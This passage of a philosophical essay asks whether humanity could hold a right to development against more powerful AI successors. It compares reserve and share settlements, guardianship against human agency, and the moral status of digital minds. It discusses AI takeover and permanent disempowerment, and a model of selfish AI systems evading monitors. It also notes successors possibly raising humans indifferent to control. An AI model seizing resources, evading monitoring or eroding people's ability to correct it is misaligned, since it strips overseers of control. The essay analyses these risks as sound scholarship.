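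Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, makes a related objection in a 2024 essay about whether superintelligent systems would leave Earth its sunlight. He argues that comparative advantage makes trading better than not trading, but not necessarily better than taking the other side's land. He also doubts that such systems would spare people just because it required them to give up very little. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, but billionaires do not give a stranger $77 just because they would never miss it. This is also a problem for the argument from capacity, which shows that successors ought to help but not that they would.

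The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he suggested that AI systems would need laws to keep peace among themselves, and that robbing humans would weaken laws they all relied on. This is plausible if many systems have similar strength and human property is hard to separate from theirs. But colonial history counts against it. British settlers in Australia had strict property law among themselves, while their courts treated Aboriginal land as if it had belonged to nobody. The High Court of Australia did not reject that doctrine until 1992.

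Giving AI systems rights early could also bring succession closer. A system that can own property and doesn't need to sleep or retire might accumulate wealth quickly, and wealth buys political influence. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio opposed AI rights in 2025 because people may need to be able to switch systems off. Salib and Goldstein could answer that an AI system is dangerous because it faces the threat of being switched off, but they would be assuming that the system's goals already conflict with ours.

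Even if reciprocity worked, it would protect only what humans own and can pay for. Contracts would not oblige AI successors to improve human life. A claim to development would therefore need either successors that accepted the duty for its own sake or people who had already secured a share of the successors' wealth.

People would have to negotiate such a share while they were still strong. But as the political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a rising power can't credibly promise to keep its word after it has grown strong enough to break it. An AI system's signed pledge would have this weakness even if the system was sincere when it signed. States and companies can still be sued, fined or voted out, so the duty humanity could best enforce is one on them not to create or empower successors until something other than a promise would hold those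 successors to the bargain.

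## Would the right secure open-ended development, or only a protected reserve?

People who bargained with AI successors while humans were still strong would have to decide what terms to ask for. At least four settlements are possible:

- Bare survival. The successors keep humans alive, but people own nothing important.
- A static reserve. Humanity keeps a fixed endowment, perhaps the Earth and the sunlight that reaches it, and has no claim to anything more.
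- A fixed share. Humanity holds a constant percentage of all resources, so its holdings grow whenever the total does.
- Freedom to expand. Nobody guarantees humanity any amount, but people may settle and use whatever is unclaimed, under the same rules as the successors.

The table tests each settlement against four parts of the right that the UN General Assembly declared in 1986.

| | Improvement | Participation | Self-determination | Fair distribution |
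|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare survival | Not required | No | No | No |
| Static reserve | Yes, up to a limit | Inside the reserve | Inside the reserve | No share in outside growth |
| Fixed share | Yes, while the total grows | Only if people manage the share | Only if people own the share | Partly |
| Freedom to expand | Possible | Yes | Yes, over what people can reach | Only if the successors leave enough to claim |

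Bare survival might not even satisfy the rule that nobody may deprive a people of its own means of subsistence, because people who live on rations depend on means that someone else controls.

A static reserve could be very comfortable. *Permanent Disempowerment Is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a future in which superintelligent AIs keep nearly everything in the reachable universe and leave humanity a tiny share. Conquerors have often mistreated people to get work or goods out of them, but the post argues that superintelligent AIs would have no use for humans and so no such motive. If they cared even slightly about human welfare, they could easily make humanity's share as good a place to live as its resources allowed. But people could never grow to match the strongest AIs, and a civilisation with a small stock of matter and energy could not last as long into the very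 distant future as one with more.

In the discussion below the post, the author adds that the AIs would make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying people direct access to the physical world. People would then hardly have sovereignty over their resources, so this version of the reserve would fail on self-determination too. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) separates surviving from flourishing, and surviving in his sense requires avoiding permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. By that standard, people kept permanently in such a reserve would not count as having survived, because they would be disempowered.

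A fixed share is better on distribution, but it matters a great deal whether people own the share or receive it as an allowance. Alaska's residents get a yearly dividend from a fund built on state oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that he had that power. Alaskans could still vote him out, whereas *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that after an AI takeover, the AI would set human incomes as it liked, possibly at zero.

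Freedom to expand gives people the most control but the least security. If AI successors could claim a thousand star systems before humans reached one, an equal right to claim unowned stars would be worth very little to humans. In 1689, the philosopher John Locke argued that people may take unowned land by working it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Freedom to expand would need a similar condition to be fair to whoever expands more slowly.

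### A reserve and a share over 200 years

Suppose total resources are 100 units and grow by 2% a year, and humanity can choose either a reserve of 10 units or 1% of the total. After t years the total is 100 × 1.02ᵗ, so the 1% share is 1.02ᵗ. It equals the reserve when

1.02ᵗ = 10, or t = ln 10 / ln 1.02 ≈ 116 years.

| Year | Total | Reserve | Reserve as a percentage of the total | 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
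| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 269 | 10 | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 724 | 10 | 1.4% | 7.2 |
| 116 | 995 | 10 | 1.0% | 9.9 |
| 200 | 5,248 | 10 | 0.2% | 52.5 |

The reserve falls from 10% of everything to about 0.2%, but the people inside it still have all 10 units. Whether that is enough depends on what they can do with those units, not on the percentage.

With a share, the percentage determines when people will have enough. Any share above zero will overtake any fixed reserve if growth continues for long enough. Even 0.1% would pass 10 units after about 233 years. But people have to survive until then. If keeping everyone alive takes 3 units, a 1% share would be too small for the first 55 years, and nobody would be left to benefit later. An obvious solution is to ask for 10 units or 1% of the total, whichever is larger.

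The share also depends on growth that might stop. If growth stopped after 100 years, the 1% share would stay at 7.2 units and never catch up. Energy use, at least, cannot grow at 2% a year indefinitely. The sunlight reaching Earth carries nearly ten thousand times the energy that people use now, but at 2% growth, energy use would reach that level in about 460 years and match the Sun's whole output in roughly 1,500. After that, a civilisation would have to spread to other stars, and because it could not travel faster than light, its growth rate would eventually fall below any fixed percentage. Over centuries, a share is still much better than a reserve, but it doesn't guarantee endless growth.

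A large share might be harder to keep than a small one. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Some of them leave humans a share x, and selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors detect a selfish system with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, then selfish systems spread whenever

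σq < x.

Suppose monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 10% of the resources of each one they catch. The expected penalty is 5%, which is enough to protect a 1% human share but not a 10% share. Mohseni expects detection to become harder as AI systems become more capable, so even the smaller share might not be safe. If the human share shrank by 2% a year while the total grew by 2%, the amount humans hold would stay almost constant.

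A reserve takes up a smaller share of the successors' wealth each year, so by year 200 they would gain very little by seizing it. Although a reserve offers humanity the least growth of any settlement, it could therefore also be the one that successors have the least reason to break.

### Does constant improvement require growing resources?

The Declaration refers to "constant improvement of the well-being", and well-being is not an amount of resources. The preamble of the draft covenant that Akram submitted describes development as "not simply" economic growth but also a means of widening people's choices to achieve a better intellectual, emotional, moral and spiritual life. Under article 3, the right cannot be realised if development is unsustainable. People living on a fixed stock of resources could satisfy all of this for a long time.

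John Stuart Mill argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that an economy with constant capital and population would still have as much room as ever for moral and social progress, and perhaps more, once people stopped being so preoccupied with getting ahead. A reserve could likewise have fairer courts, better schools and better music every century without acquiring more land.

There is also evidence that health and wealth can move separately. Amartya Sen gives a British example in his 1985 lectures on the standard of living (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024). Between 1780 and 1820 the death rate fell quite steadily, although working-class purchasing power hardly rose. Over the next twenty years people seem to have become slightly better off, but the death rate stopped falling and then rose. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (2000) finds that in the early 1990s men in China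 and the Indian state of Kerala were more likely to reach old age than African American men, whose incomes were many times higher.

Technology can also make a fixed stock of resources go further. In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, people need only 1/s of the original resources to be as well off as they were before AI. With a tenfold improvement, a tenth is enough. AI successors could supply much of this improvement while giving up almost nothing, because sharing a cure or a design does not use it up.

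These arguments show that people can improve their lives without more resources, but not that they can do so forever. Kerala did well largely by providing schooling and basic health care, which other places had already developed. Producing new knowledge may require growing inputs. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Mohseni also points out that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

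Population growth would also shrink each person's share of a fixed reserve. If the number of people grew by 0.5% a year, each share would be about 63% smaller after 200 years. People could avoid this by having fewer children, but then the size of the reserve would limit one of the most personal choices they make.

People might also need more resources because, as Sen argues, some capabilities cost more in a richer society. A capability, in his sense, is something a person is able to do or be. Following Adam Smith, he gives the example of appearing in public without shame, which takes more expensive clothes where everybody else dresses well. Following conversations also costs more where most people own a television. Being well nourished, however, takes roughly the same food anywhere. Humans living alongside AI successors might similarly need the same amount of grain as before but far more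 computing power to follow a public debate or check a contract. A stock that was enough in year 0 could therefore still feed people but become too small for them to participate in society.

Improvement can also be constant and still have a ceiling. Suppose the quality of life in the reserve starts at 100, rises by 10 in the first century, by 5 in the second, by 2.5 in the third, and so on. It rises every century but never reaches 120. The successors could truthfully claim to have provided constant improvement, although they set the limit when they fixed the size of the reserve.

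Constant improvement probably does not require growing resources for the first few centuries, and perhaps for much longer. But open-ended development eventually requires that humanity be able to obtain more, because a permanently fixed stock limits which futures people can choose. Humanity would need to rely on other parts of the right to claim that ability.

### Is enough all that anyone is owed?

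AI successors could reply that people with a good life have no reason to care who owns the rest of the galaxy. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence of this attitude in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He thought it mattered morally that everyone had enough, and that once they did, it would not matter in itself whether some had more than others. In one of his examples, ten people each need 5 units of something to survive, but there are only 40 units. Dividing them equally would kill everyone, while dividing them unequally could save eight. Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, reports that Frankfurt's later book *On Inequality* reprints the argument and still concludes that economic equality is not a moral ideal.

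Frankfurt's "enough" means more than survival, so successors that merely kept people alive would not meet it. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, describes it as a standard of reasonable contentment that involves no comparison with others. If 10 units gave everyone a life they could reasonably be content with, the reserve would therefore still meet the standard in year 200, when the successors would have more than 500 times as much as humanity.

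Someone who thinks that equality matters in itself would object to that gap even if nobody was poor. But this view implies that destroying most of the successors' wealth would be an improvement in one respect, even if no human gained anything. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, called this the levelling-down objection. He described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, an extra unit does more good if it goes to someone who has 10 than to someone who has 5,000, assuming both would benefit from it. People's claim to more gets weaker as their lives get better, but it never disappears.

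The priority view seems the best fit for humanity's case. It doesn't require humans to match AI successors, which they could not do, or require the successors to waste anything. It also explains why a comfortable population might still have a claim to part of the gains. Frankfurt could answer that a weak claim to a slightly better life doesn't oblige anyone to give people a share of the stars. The priority view alone is not enough to refute him, because it is about which outcomes are better, not who owes what.

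Even Frankfurt accepted that inequality can be bad because of its effects, such as giving the rich too much political influence. AI successors with 99.8% of all resources could outbid people for necessities and rewrite the agreement that protected the reserve. A defender of sufficiency who wanted people to have enough permanently would therefore also have to worry about inequality.

The legal texts begin with sufficiency, protecting a people's means of subsistence and promising access to food, housing and health care. In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), the philosopher Paula Casal separates the claim that it is important for people to reach a threshold from the claim that nothing about distribution matters above it. The drafters accepted the first claim but rejected the second. They called for constant improvement, which has no threshold at which it stops. In the Declaration's preamble,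 the General Assembly called equality of opportunity for development "a prerogative both of nations and of individuals who make up nations", and in article 4 it called for faster development in poorer countries.

The draft treaty goes a little further. Under article 15, states recognise that marginalised groups may need special measures to achieve "de facto equality" (equality in practice and not only in law) in enjoying the right. The article on cooperation directs aid to states "where the need is greatest", which is close to the priority view. None of these provisions requires equal incomes, but together they favour equal opportunity and special concern for the worst off over a bare minimum for everyone.

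The historian Samuel Moyn argued in *Not Enough* (2018) that human rights in general became a way to secure minimum provision while inequality grew. He contrasted them with the campaign for a new economic order, which aimed for more equality between nations. The right to development came partly from that campaign, so even in its diluted final wording it is more egalitarian than most human rights.

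The fair distribution in article 2 applies within the population that a state governs. Between nations, the Declaration promises only equal opportunity, which is weaker. If humans and AI successors lived in one economy under one set of laws, humans could argue by analogy for a fair share of everything it produced. If humans accepted a separate reserve, they would be more like a small foreign country and could claim much less. Humanity might therefore lose its best argument for a share by accepting a static reserve, even if life inside it was excellent.

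### Guardians who make every decision

Suppose AI successors are as generous as anyone could wish. They double the human lifespan, end poverty and give every child a brilliant teacher. They also decide where people live, what people study, which laws people obey and which projects people pursue. Their decisions are nearly always better for human welfare than people's own would be.

Sen's distinction between well-being and agency helps identify what these people lack. Well-being is how well a person's own life goes. An agent, as he uses the word in *Development as Freedom*, is someone who acts and brings about change, and whose achievements can be judged by her own values and aims. A person who dies winning a fight for a cause has succeeded as an agent without gaining in well-being. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen treats these as two ways of seeing a person,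 neither of which can be reduced to the other.

A group of people might, for example, want to build a city on Mars even though their lives there would be shorter and harder. Guardians who cared only about well-being would refuse to let them go, and by the guardians' own standard that would be right. But no amount of extra comfort at home would give the group what it wanted.

The guardians could try to solve this by predicting what each person would choose and ordering her to do it. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, describes a similar case, in which Natasha decides to go out for the evening. Authoritarian guardians of society would violate her freedom if they forced her to stay at home, but also if they ordered her to go out. In the second case she keeps most of her opportunity but loses what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom, because someone else has made the decision.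 He thinks human rights protect both opportunity and process, and that measuring what people are able to do or be cannot fully capture the process aspect.

Article 2 of the Declaration describes the human person as "the active participant and beneficiary" of the right to development. The guardians' population would only be beneficiaries, and their gains in health and income would not pass Sengupta's test. Sen similarly holds in *Development as Freedom* that people without political liberty are deprived of something important even if they are economically secure.

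But people already leave many decisions to others, and few would want to approve every change to a power grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines meaningful agency in a way that does not require people to supervise every action or understand every part of the systems they rely on. It defines permanent disempowerment, for people who survive, as losing effective influence with no realistic way to get it back. A patient under anaesthetic has given up a lot of control, but she chose the operation and can find another surgeon next time. By this test, people could delegate almost everything to AI guardians without losing their agency, as long as they could take the decisions back in practice.

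That condition is hard to keep. Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems draft and interpret most laws, the rules may become incomprehensible to humans. People cannot sensibly revoke a decision they don't understand. Their skills would also decline after a few generations without practice, so taking back control could become more dangerous every year.

People might also give up control willingly. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people become "happy slaves" who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, because making decisions is tiring. If everyone agreed to this, a defender of the guardians could call it self-determination. Mill rejected a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859), on the grounds that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up the freedom that would justify letting him choose. A simpler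 objection to a permanent handover is that people born afterwards would never have agreed to it.

Guardians would also have to decide what a good life is. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing, and when an AI may resist what a person wants for the sake of her long-term good. The right to development gives at least part of an answer, because participation would mean little if people could choose how to pursue development but never its goals.

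Respecting human agency would probably demand more of AI successors than providing comfort. Mohseni agrees that people who care only about consumption become easy to satisfy. People who also value being able to correct the AI are better off than they were before AI only if the AI cares enough about them to accept correction. Successors that wanted to reduce this burden would have a reason to raise generations with no interest in control. Those generations might sincerely say they were content, but their contentment would be poor evidence that nobody had wronged them.

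None of this settles how much welfare people should be willing to give up for agency. If human government led to a million more deaths a year than AI government, many reasonable people would choose the AI guardians. Under the right to development, permanent rule by guardians is wrong even if they are kind, but the right's drafters never had to weigh that wrong against so many deaths.

### What Indigenous peoples can already claim

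For centuries, stronger societies have made decisions for Indigenous peoples, sometimes with good intentions. In 1887 the US Congress passed a law to divide tribal reservations into family farms. Many reformers who supported it believed that private property would help Native Americans prosper. The people who lived on the reservations had little say in the policy, and reservation status did not protect their land, which shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

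Partly in response to histories like this, the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in September 2007, by 144 votes to 4. Article 23 gives these peoples the right to set their own priorities for development and choose how to pursue them. They also have the right to be actively involved in health, housing and other programmes that affect them and, as far as possible, to run those programmes through their own institutions. States must also take measures to ensure continuing improvement in these peoples' economic and social conditions. A state therefore may not neglect a people because it governs itself, and providing better clinics does not justify taking over.

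Article 17 of the draft covenant would put much of this into a treaty. Indigenous Peoples could pursue development in every sphere "in accordance with their own needs and interests". States would have to consult them in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. A government could argue that this wording requires it to seek consent but not to get it. The Endorois ruling is stricter, since it requires actual consent to projects with a major impact on the community's land.

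This is probably the closest legal model for humanity's position. It gives a weaker people control over its own priorities, without requiring it to become as powerful as its neighbours or to want the same things. Applied to AI successors, it would forbid the generous guardians from running human schools and hospitals without giving people a say. It would also let people choose a slower or stranger kind of progress than the successors recommended.

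The comparison fails in several places, though. The Ogiek have lawyers who can read a Kenyan forestry plan as well as any official. Humans might be unable to understand what AI successors intended to do, even if the successors explained it honestly, and then their consent would not be informed. Indigenous peoples can also vote in national elections, find allies among other citizens and appeal to foreign courts and newspapers, whereas humanity could look for allies only among the successors.

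The basis of the claim is different too. Indigenous peoples have land rights largely because they were there first and others dispossessed them. Humans could make a similar argument about the Earth, but no human has lived near another star, so it would not cover most of the resources that open-ended development might eventually need.

These rights do not entitle a people to expand either. An Indigenous community can recover land it has lost, refuse a mine or claim royalties from a game reserve, but it has no right to acquire new territory because its population or ambitions have grown. The 2007 declaration also preserves the territorial integrity of existing states. If humanity had the same rights, it could govern its reserve, expect help in improving life there and share in the profits when successors used it, but it would have no claim to anything outside the reserve.

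## Would AI successors have an equal or stronger claim to development?

If humans asked for resources outside their reserve, AI successors could reply that they needed those resources for their own development. Rich states make a similar argument when they put their own citizens first, and it has some force because those citizens have rights too. The argument's force for AI successors would depend on whether they could also have a claim to development.

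### Who the legal texts include

In 1986 the UN General Assembly gave the right to development to "every human person and all peoples". The words "every human person" exclude an AI system, however intelligent. *The Human Right to Development as a New Foundation for International Economic Law* (Desierto, 2023) quotes the April 2022 draft of the treaty as still giving the right to "every human person and peoples". Article 4 of the final version, which Akram submitted in July 2023, gave it to "every individual and all peoples".

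The new wording probably doesn't extend the right to AI systems, even though an AI system could be an individual in the everyday sense of a single, separate thing. The preamble still calls the right a human right and derives it from the dignity of the human family. Kanade (2023) explains in *Second revised text of the draft of the convention on the right to development*, a commentary on an earlier version, that the drafters worked from treaties that "focus on human beings as the right-holders". The drafters most likely changed the wording for consistency, since the draft refers to "individuals and peoples" in many other places.

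Legal personality would not make an AI system a holder of the right either. The draft gives legal persons a duty not to take part in violating the right, but article 4 does not give them the right. Article 8 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include birth "or other status", but it protects existing holders from unequal treatment and does not create new ones, so it would not help an AI system to argue that being built instead of born is a status.

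AI successors are harder to exclude from "all peoples", because neither text explicitly requires a people's members to be human. A million copies of one AI model that ran in the same data centres and traded with one another would share a history, a language, an outlook and an economy, and so would have more of the features on UNESCO's list than humanity has. A court would almost certainly still refuse to call them a people, since everyone who drew up these texts had human groups in mind. But humanity also needs a generous reading of "people", and it would be awkward to ask for one while insisting on a strict reading for everyone else.

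Kanade reports that the drafters refused to extend self-determination to individuals, so a single AI system could not claim it. They also rejected wording that might have let anyone except the right's holders set development priorities. If communities of AI systems became holders, they would gain a say in those priorities, and the systems might greatly outnumber humans.

### Equal status and uncertain minds

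Lawmakers have wrongly excluded many groups before, so the wording can't settle whether AI successors ought to have the right. If rights rest on interests, as Raz argues, the reasons for a human right to development would also seem to apply to any AI successors with interests in learning, continuing to exist and completing their projects.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, support this with two principles of non-discrimination. Under these principles, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials or came into existence in different ways. A perfect digital copy of a person's brain would therefore have the same moral status as that person.

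Most AI successors would not be copies of anyone. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and they accept that our duties to very different minds might differ. The principles therefore rule out one bad reason for denying AI systems the right to development, but they don't show that any particular system qualifies.

A mind can also have interests without having an interest in development. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, a designer could build a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a certain red button at least once. That mind would soon have everything it wanted, and constant improvement would not benefit it. An AI system that wanted to keep learning mathematics forever would have a much stronger claim to development.

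The usual reply is that nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. *Digital Minds*, a list of research questions, says it is highly uncertain whether companies will have a commercial reason to build conscious systems. It also mentions well-known AI researchers who are trying to build in markers of consciousness, such as a global workspace (a store of information shared by many specialised parts of a mind). A system without experiences could participate in development and contribute to it, but it is doubtful that it could enjoy development in a morally relevant sense.

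Uncertainty about whether machines are conscious is a good reason to put a hungry person ahead of a machine. It is a weaker reason once people are comfortable and there are very many machines. If there were 80 trillion AI successors and a 1% chance that they were conscious, the expected number of conscious successors would be 800 billion, about a hundred times the human population.

Pope Leo XIV rejects AI rights. On 30 October 2026 he told AI researchers at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons". According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he warned that granting machines rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed "to confront a faceless entity". Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reports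 that he also wanted people to be able to challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

His warning about responsibility is persuasive as long as companies build and sell these systems. But it is a reason to keep the companies liable, and has no bearing on whether the systems can suffer. A law could protect AI systems from cruelty, as many laws protect animals, without letting a manufacturer blame them for an accident. The warning would also be much weaker if AI successors held power in their own right, because there might be no human whose responsibility could be hidden.

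The Pope's description of machines as tools would create a problem for humanity's own claim, because a tool can't owe anyone anything. People who accept it should direct their claim at whoever controls the tools. A middle position gives AI successors duties but no right to development, much like companies under the draft treaty. This is consistent, but would be hard to defend if the successors turned out to be conscious.

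### Minds that gain more from the same resources

AI successors might have a stronger claim than humans. Nozick objected to utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much welfare as possible, by imagining "utility monsters", creatures that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be like this. They use the less pejorative term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

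They describe nine ways this might happen. The simplest is that digital minds could need little energy to run. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life from the same energy. Digital minds could also multiply as fast as someone could build hardware for them.

Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people do. Running faster takes more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to the speed, so it would not necessarily produce more experience per unit of energy. But a rich digital mind could spend its wealth on fitting a thousand years of thought into one, and so go on benefiting from wealth long after a human had run out of good uses for it.

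Digital minds might also enjoy more intense pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because an animal that stays in a fire even briefly can lose every chance to reproduce, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer designing a digital mind would not have to keep that imbalance. This is much more speculative than the point about running costs, but their argument doesn't depend on any one of the nine reasons they give.

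*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that rapid reproduction, the first item on the earlier paper's list, only makes digital minds numerous, whereas a super-beneficiary is by definition an individual who gains more than a human would. The distinction matters for a right that each person holds. If a billion minds that would each gain only modestly want the electricity that keeps one woman alive, none of them has a stronger claim than she does. Philosophers disagree about whether their claims combine into a stronger one. If the claims don't combine, only minds that individually gain more could have a stronger claim than hers.

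### Is 0.01% enough?

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources:

- Policy A gives everything to humans.
- Policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that would benefit from them far more than humans do: (A) humans get everything, (B) the digital minds get everything, or (C) the digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. It estimates that C is about 99.99% as good as B for a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare, and that C "may" be more than 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective. If both estimates are right, C could give each side nearly everything it wants.

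The utilitarian figure is sound if digital minds turn resources into welfare at a constant rate. They could do that by running twice as many minds on twice as much hardware, so giving up 0.01% of the resources would reduce their total welfare by about 0.01%.

The human figure is a judgement, for which the paper contains no calculation. It depends on how rich the world becomes and how much people gain from being richer. Suppose that the human population stays the same, and that total resources grow to T times what humans have today. Policy C then leaves humans with T/10,000 times what they have now. One assumption is that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to human welfare. Measured as improvements on today, C is then worth this fraction of A:

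(log₁₀ T − 4) / log₁₀ T

A more favourable assumption is that human welfare has a ceiling, and that each doubling of resources halves the remaining distance to it. The fraction is then

(1 − 10,000/T) / (1 − 1/T).

| Total resources, compared with today | Human resources under C, compared with today | C as a share of A, no ceiling | C as a share of A, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand times | The same | 0% | 0% |
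| 1 million times | 100 times | 33% | 99% |
| 10 trillion times | 1 billion times | 69% | Almost 100% |
| 10²⁴ times | 10²⁰ times | 83% | Almost 100% |

The Sun's total output is roughly ten trillion times the energy people use now, and the output of all the stars in our galaxy is roughly 10²⁴ times as much as people use. If human welfare has no ceiling, the fraction would not reach 90% until resources were 10⁴⁰ times today's. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is therefore reasonable if human welfare levels off but too optimistic otherwise.

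The first row is a more urgent problem. A 0.01% share would leave people poorer than they are now until total resources pass ten thousand times today's level. That would take about 465 years at 2% annual growth and about 35 years at 30%. People would need a guaranteed minimum until then, as they would under any small percentage share.

With that minimum in place, the calculation strongly supports giving humans a generous amount, because it would do people enormous good and take almost nothing from the successors. The same calculation counts against an unlimited human claim. Suppose total resources are ten trillion times today's and humans ask for 1% instead of 0.01%. Their position improves from 69% to 85% of the best they could have if there is no ceiling, and hardly improves if there is one. In either case, the successors give up 99 times the original 0.01%. Without a ceiling, humans could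 gain the last 15 points only by taking everything the successors had left.

These percentages measure only welfare, so they leave out whether people would own their 0.01% or receive it as an allowance.

A strict utilitarian would still prefer B, because if AI successors numbered 80 trillion, the human share could have supported another 8 billion of them. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian view implies people ought to hand over everything and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They recommend C as a compromise, partly because nobody can be sure which moral theory is right and partly because both sides might otherwise fight for everything.

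### Should AI replace humanity?

Some people think replacement could be good in itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth but would be our children. Parents often hope their children will surpass them, and every generation eventually gives way to the next. On this view, the next generation would be artificial. But children can usually flourish without the rest of the family dying out, and parents can be proud of a child who surpasses them without wanting that to happen.

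Others base their case on total welfare. If digital minds could live far better lives than ours and in far greater numbers, a future without them might lose most of its possible value. This is a serious argument for creating such minds but a much weaker one for replacing humanity, because policy C would secure 99.99% of the benefit with humans still alive. Advocates of full replacement have to argue that the remaining 0.01% is worth the end of humanity.

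The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make a more modest proposal in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), which is to prepare AI successors that would take over only if a pandemic, runaway climate change or some other catastrophe wiped people out. In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler objects that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. If the catastrophe were a hostile superintelligence, for instance, friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors from it could presumably have protected humans too. But he concedes that having no plan for the worst case could be irresponsible.

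Erler's main doubt is whether a world of unconscious AI successors would be worth having. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we became superb pianists or wrote an ambitious novel in that state, and he thinks few would. A planet of unconscious machines making discoveries that nobody experiences might be similarly empty. He finds the case for successors much stronger if they are conscious. Uncertainty about this is therefore a strong reason not to replace people, and if people gave way to machines that turned out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

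Many people would resist replacement even by conscious, happy machines, because they care about humanity in particular. Bernard Williams defended this attitude in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and suggested that a person who agreed with them would have forgotten which side he was on. Williams held that there is no cosmic point of view from which human concerns count for little, and that people value things from within a human life and may give weight to someone simply because she is human.

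Racists have also claimed a right to favour their own kind, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be any different. Williams thought it would be, because racists nearly always try to justify themselves with false claims about the people they despise, while loyalty to humanity needs no such claims. That is a real difference, but it would not satisfy a conscious AI system that humans had treated badly. A weaker principle would let people favour members of their own communities, much as states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, people following this principle might favour some AI systems over some humans. For example, a man may be closer to the AI assistant he has talked to every day for ten years than to a stranger on another continent.

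A bigger drawback of partiality for humanity's claim is that if humans may favour humans, AI successors may presumably favour AI successors, and the successors would have most of the resources. Loyalty to our own kind can justify people in pressing their claim, or in refusing to create successors at all, but it gives the successors no reason to accept the claim. Partiality also has limits for both sides, just as a mother may spend her savings on her son's education but may not steal another child's school fees.

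Existing people's rights are a firmer basis for resisting replacement. Jan Narveson held that morality requires making people happy but does not require creating more happy people. On that view, never creating a digital mind does not wrong it, but killing people or taking their homes to make room for it would wrong them. As Shulman and Bostrom note, the strict version implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who do not exist yet, which most people reject. A milder version that gives existing people extra weight avoids this implication and still favours setting resources aside for humans.

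Narveson's principle is more useful before succession than after it. If AI successors are persons, their interests also count once they exist. Living humans would keep their rights against being killed or robbed, but replacement could happen without violating those rights, for example if people gradually stopped having children because life with AI companions was more pleasant.

A gentle extinction like that would need a different objection. G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. Few museums would destroy a good painting to make space for a better one. Humanity's languages, friendships and unfinished projects seem valuable in this way, and a more efficient source of welfare would not preserve them. Cohen's argument does not show that preservation outweighs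 every possible gain, but it doesn't have to if humans and AI successors can coexist, because the successors would then gain very little from humanity's disappearance.

### Equal opportunity for unequal groups

In 1986 the UN General Assembly promised equality of opportunity for development both to nations and to individuals. These two kinds of equality already conflict between countries, because populations differ so much in size, and the conflict would be far greater between humans and AI successors. If there were 9,999 digital minds for every human, equal shares for individuals would leave humanity with 0.01% of everything, while equal shares for the two groups would give it half. Giving half to one ten-thousandth of the population would be hard to justify, but under equal individual shares, humanity's portion would depend on how many copies the successors choose to make.

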